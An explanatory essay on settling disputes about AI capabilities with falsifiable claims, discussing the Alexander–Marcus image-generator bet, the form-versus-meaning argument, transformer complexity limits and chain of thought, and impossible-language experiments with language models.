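People who disagree about what networks will be able to do can agree in advance on what evidence would settle the question. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly. DALL-E 2, the best generator at the time, drew the right parts but combined them wrongly. Given a request for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Vitor thought that solving this would take a real internal model of the world, which he did not expect soon.

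They fixed five prompts. On 1 June 2025 the best generator would produce ten pictures for each, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. Gwern would decide any dispute. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recounts what followed:

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
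| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022 Alexander counted three successes and announced that he had won. Readers objected, and a team of professional evaluators accepted only one of the three. For instance, a robot that was supposed to be a farmer in a cathedral did not look much like a farmer. Without the written terms and an outside judge, the two sides would probably have gone on disagreeing about what counted as a success.

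The terms were generous enough that an unreliable generator could have met them. A generator that gets each picture right only one time in five, independently of the others, has an 89 per cent chance of at least one good picture in ten, and about a 99 per cent chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. The actual result was much better. Alexander reports that all five pictures came out right on the first try, which would happen only about three times in 10,000 with that generator.

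In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the generator had mastered the problem. He objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them. He also asked ChatGPT 4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself reported a failure on a more complicated prompt about a fox.

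These failures refute the claim that the generator can draw whatever anyone describes. They are weaker evidence that it had memorised the five prompts, because Marcus's prompt was harder as well as new. He also tried a new prompt of about the same difficulty as the old ones, which described a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. The generator drew it correctly. A fair test for memorisation would use many new prompts with the same number of objects and relations as the original five.

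Marcus then predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" needs a definition before anyone can bet on it. He says he found half a dozen within an hour, so the two sides could give a stranger an hour with the best generator available at the time. Marcus would lose if the stranger found fewer than six failures that a judge accepted. They would also have to exclude prompts that a competent illustrator would get wrong.

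Alexander argues more broadly that every time people have said AI could never do something without real understanding, better pattern-matching has done it. Even if that were true of every past case, extending it to claims that nobody has refuted yet would be an induction. The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, especially when they rest on the same kind of evidence as the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that AI will overcome any particular remaining limit.

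### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that learning to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define *form* as the marks or sounds of a language, and *meaning* as the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because it has access only to the forms.

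Bowman finds the argument convincing under some ordinary definitions of meaning, but points out that it makes no prediction about text-only tasks. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text and use it for every translation. By such a definition, the program would still work without meaning, however good its translations were. The argument also does not cover models that learn from pictures as well as text.

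Other researchers have cited Bender and Koller as if they had found a fault in the behaviour of particular models. One paper used their claim to justify a new training technique for language models. If the argument is sound, no such technique can help, because a model that still learns only from text cannot learn meaning as they define it.

But Bender and Koller went beyond the definition. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. An islander then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. They claimed that the octopus would have nothing useful to say. They also reported that GPT-2 did badly on a similar request and on some simple sums.

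The expectation that a system trained on text will fail at such requests doesn't follow from the definition. It is falsifiable, and language models that can do school arithmetic have refuted part of it. Someone who accepts the definition can still say that those models have no access to meaning, because that claim doesn't depend on whether they can add.

### Changing a definition after a success

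Sceptics often respond to a success by saying that the task did not require intelligence, reasoning or understanding. Sometimes they are right. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess. Anyone could check this, and it was a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

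A critic who says only that Deep Blue's chess "isn't real intelligence" gives no such reason and could say the same after any result. As with the ad hoc rescue of a theory, the change is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction that could fail. A critic of ARC-AGI-3 might say that Astra won by recognising familiar types of game and predict that it will fail at a new type which most people solve quickly. If Astra then succeeds, the critic was wrong. The critic should also admit that the old claim has failed, as Marcus did about the bet, and should not hold the model to a standard that people would fail too.

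ARC Prize openly plans to replace its tests as models pass them. It says it aims to measure the gap between AI and human learning, which it calls a moving target. Each version tests a definite claim, which a model can refute by passing. The broader claim that some gap remains is existential, so passing every test so far does not refute it. But if designers search hard for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, and no longer find any, that will be evidence that the gap has closed.

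### A proved limit and how models escape it

Some claims about what networks cannot do are theorems. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved one about transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assume that:

- the transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is;
- for an input of n tokens, it stores each number with a precision of at most some constant times log n bits;
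- it answers as soon as it has read the input, without writing anything in between.

They prove that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can then compute whatever the transformer computes. A threshold circuit is a network of simple switches, each of which turns on if enough of its inputs are on. Its depth is the number of switches a signal must pass through in sequence. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

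Tracking shuffled cups seems to lie outside this class. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a list of swaps. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length only if TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most experts believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer that meets the three assumptions can track five cups through lists of every length. This limit does not apply to four cups, because threshold circuits can track them.

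A model can get around the limit by writing down the arrangement after every swap. With cups A to E, it might write:

| Swap | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so the work per row doesn't grow with the length of the list. The model no longer meets the third assumption, because it runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. The number of operations it can do in sequence therefore grows as it writes more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that, for a slightly generalised transformer, a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems of this kind.

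No experiment can refute a valid theorem, but people can misapply one. This theorem concerns lists of swaps of every length. For lists of up to 100 swaps, a large enough transformer can meet the theorem's assumptions and still answer at once, so a model that does this is not a counterexample. The theorem also doesn't give a length at which a particular model will fail.

The theorem also does not explain every failure that writing out steps fixes. On the Web of Lies puzzles, PaLM did no better than guessing until it wrote out its reasoning. But whether the last person tells the truth depends only on whether the number of "lies" statements is odd or even, which a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute. The theorem therefore does not rule out a transformer solving these puzzles without written steps, so PaLM's failure must have another cause, perhaps its training.

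The positive theorem shows only that some setting of the weights can perform the task, and training may never find that setting. A model that writes out a long list of arrangements can still fail because errors accumulate, as the models did with the Tower of Hanoi.

### Possible and impossible languages

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in a 2023 essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language has rules that no human language uses and that, they say, no child could acquire in the normal way. An example is a rule that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence. Human languages place such words by their relation to phrases, which can have any number of words. Chomsky and his co-authors argued that if language models learn both kinds of language equally well,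 we can learn nothing from them about why human languages are as they are.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made several altered languages by applying different rules to about 100 million words of English, then trained new GPT-2-type networks on each. Some rules shuffled the words of a sentence, and others reversed part or all of it. Another group of languages used a marker to show whether a verb was singular or plural. The marker came directly after the verb in the control language and four words or tokens later in the altered ones.

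Kallini and colleagues compared the languages by measuring *perplexity*, which is lower when a network predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means the network was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The networks learned ordinary English best and randomly shuffled English worst, with the other languages in between. In the marker languages, networks predicted the marker better when it stood next to the verb. The researchers concluded that the networks do not learn all these languages equally well, contrary to Chomsky's claim.

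The result for random shuffling only weakly supports this. A sentence of five different words has 120 possible orders. If each is equally likely, even a perfect learner can't predict the order. Shuffling can add as much as log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty per sentence, or 1.4 bits per word, which would multiply the perplexity by about 2.6. The networks' poor score therefore partly reflects randomness that no learner could overcome. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Large language models are not about natural language*, following the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. They argue that randomly shuffled text has no structure, so it is not a language at all, possible or impossible.

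Critics also say that the other differences were small or had a simpler cause. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the networks learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. It attributes the remaining difficulty to complexity, since several arbitrary word orders are harder to learn than one. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study never compared a rule based on counting with one based on phrases. A marker directly after the verb does not require the network to find the end of a phrase. It is also closer to the verb than the marker in the altered languages, so the advantage may have come from the shorter distance.

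Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from least to most impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also calls this ranking arbitrary, because they did not explain by what measure one language is more impossible than another. Chomsky's side points out that a model can learn an impossible rule if its training data contain one, but the paper gives this point little weight because people can learn odd rules too.

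Bolhuis and colleagues cite two studies, including *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), in which language models did equally well with normal and reversed text. They infer that models do not distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Reversal is a poor test of this because it loses no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. It also keeps phrases together ("the old dog" becomes "dog old the"), so a learner that relied on phrases could use them just as well in reversed text. We should therefore expect equal scores whether or not the models use phrases.

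Both sides have refuted something, but they were testing different claims:

| Claim | What would refute it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn every impossible language as easily as English | One impossible language that they reliably find harder | Refuted, if structured languages with small differences count |
| Models find every impossible language clearly harder than English | One that they learn about as easily | Refuted |
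| Models find phrase-based rules easier than equally complex counting rules | No difference between well-matched languages | Undecided |

The first claim is the literal meaning of "with equal facility". The third is closer to what the dispute is about, because a model that merely learns simple languages more easily would also have more difficulty with some impossible ones. Bolhuis and colleagues overstate their case when they write that models learn impossible languages "just as well" as possible ones, since they also offer an explanation for the differences.

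Newer experiments have not settled the third claim. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports that models learned impossible languages less well, this time with rules that depend on fixed word positions. These rules are more relevant than random shuffling, but a difference supports phrase-based learning only if the languages are equally complex. A better test would compare two equally unpredictable artificial languages with the same words. One would put the marker at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, and the other would put it a fixed number of words after the verb, equal to the average length of those phrases. Researchers would need to match how predictable the two positions are, train many networks on each language, and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If they found no such difference, they would still need a positive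 control, such as a network built to use phrases, to show that the test could have detected a preference.

The evidence about humans is also uncertain. It would be unethical to raise a child in an impossible language, so the claim that children cannot acquire one rests partly on the absence of such languages in the world and partly on indirect experiments. Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain scans in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to rules based on word position. Those scans measured brain activity, while Kallini and colleagues measured how well neural networks predicted text. To show that models and people differ in which languages they learn easily, researchers would have to give both the same small artificial languages and compare how many examples each needed.
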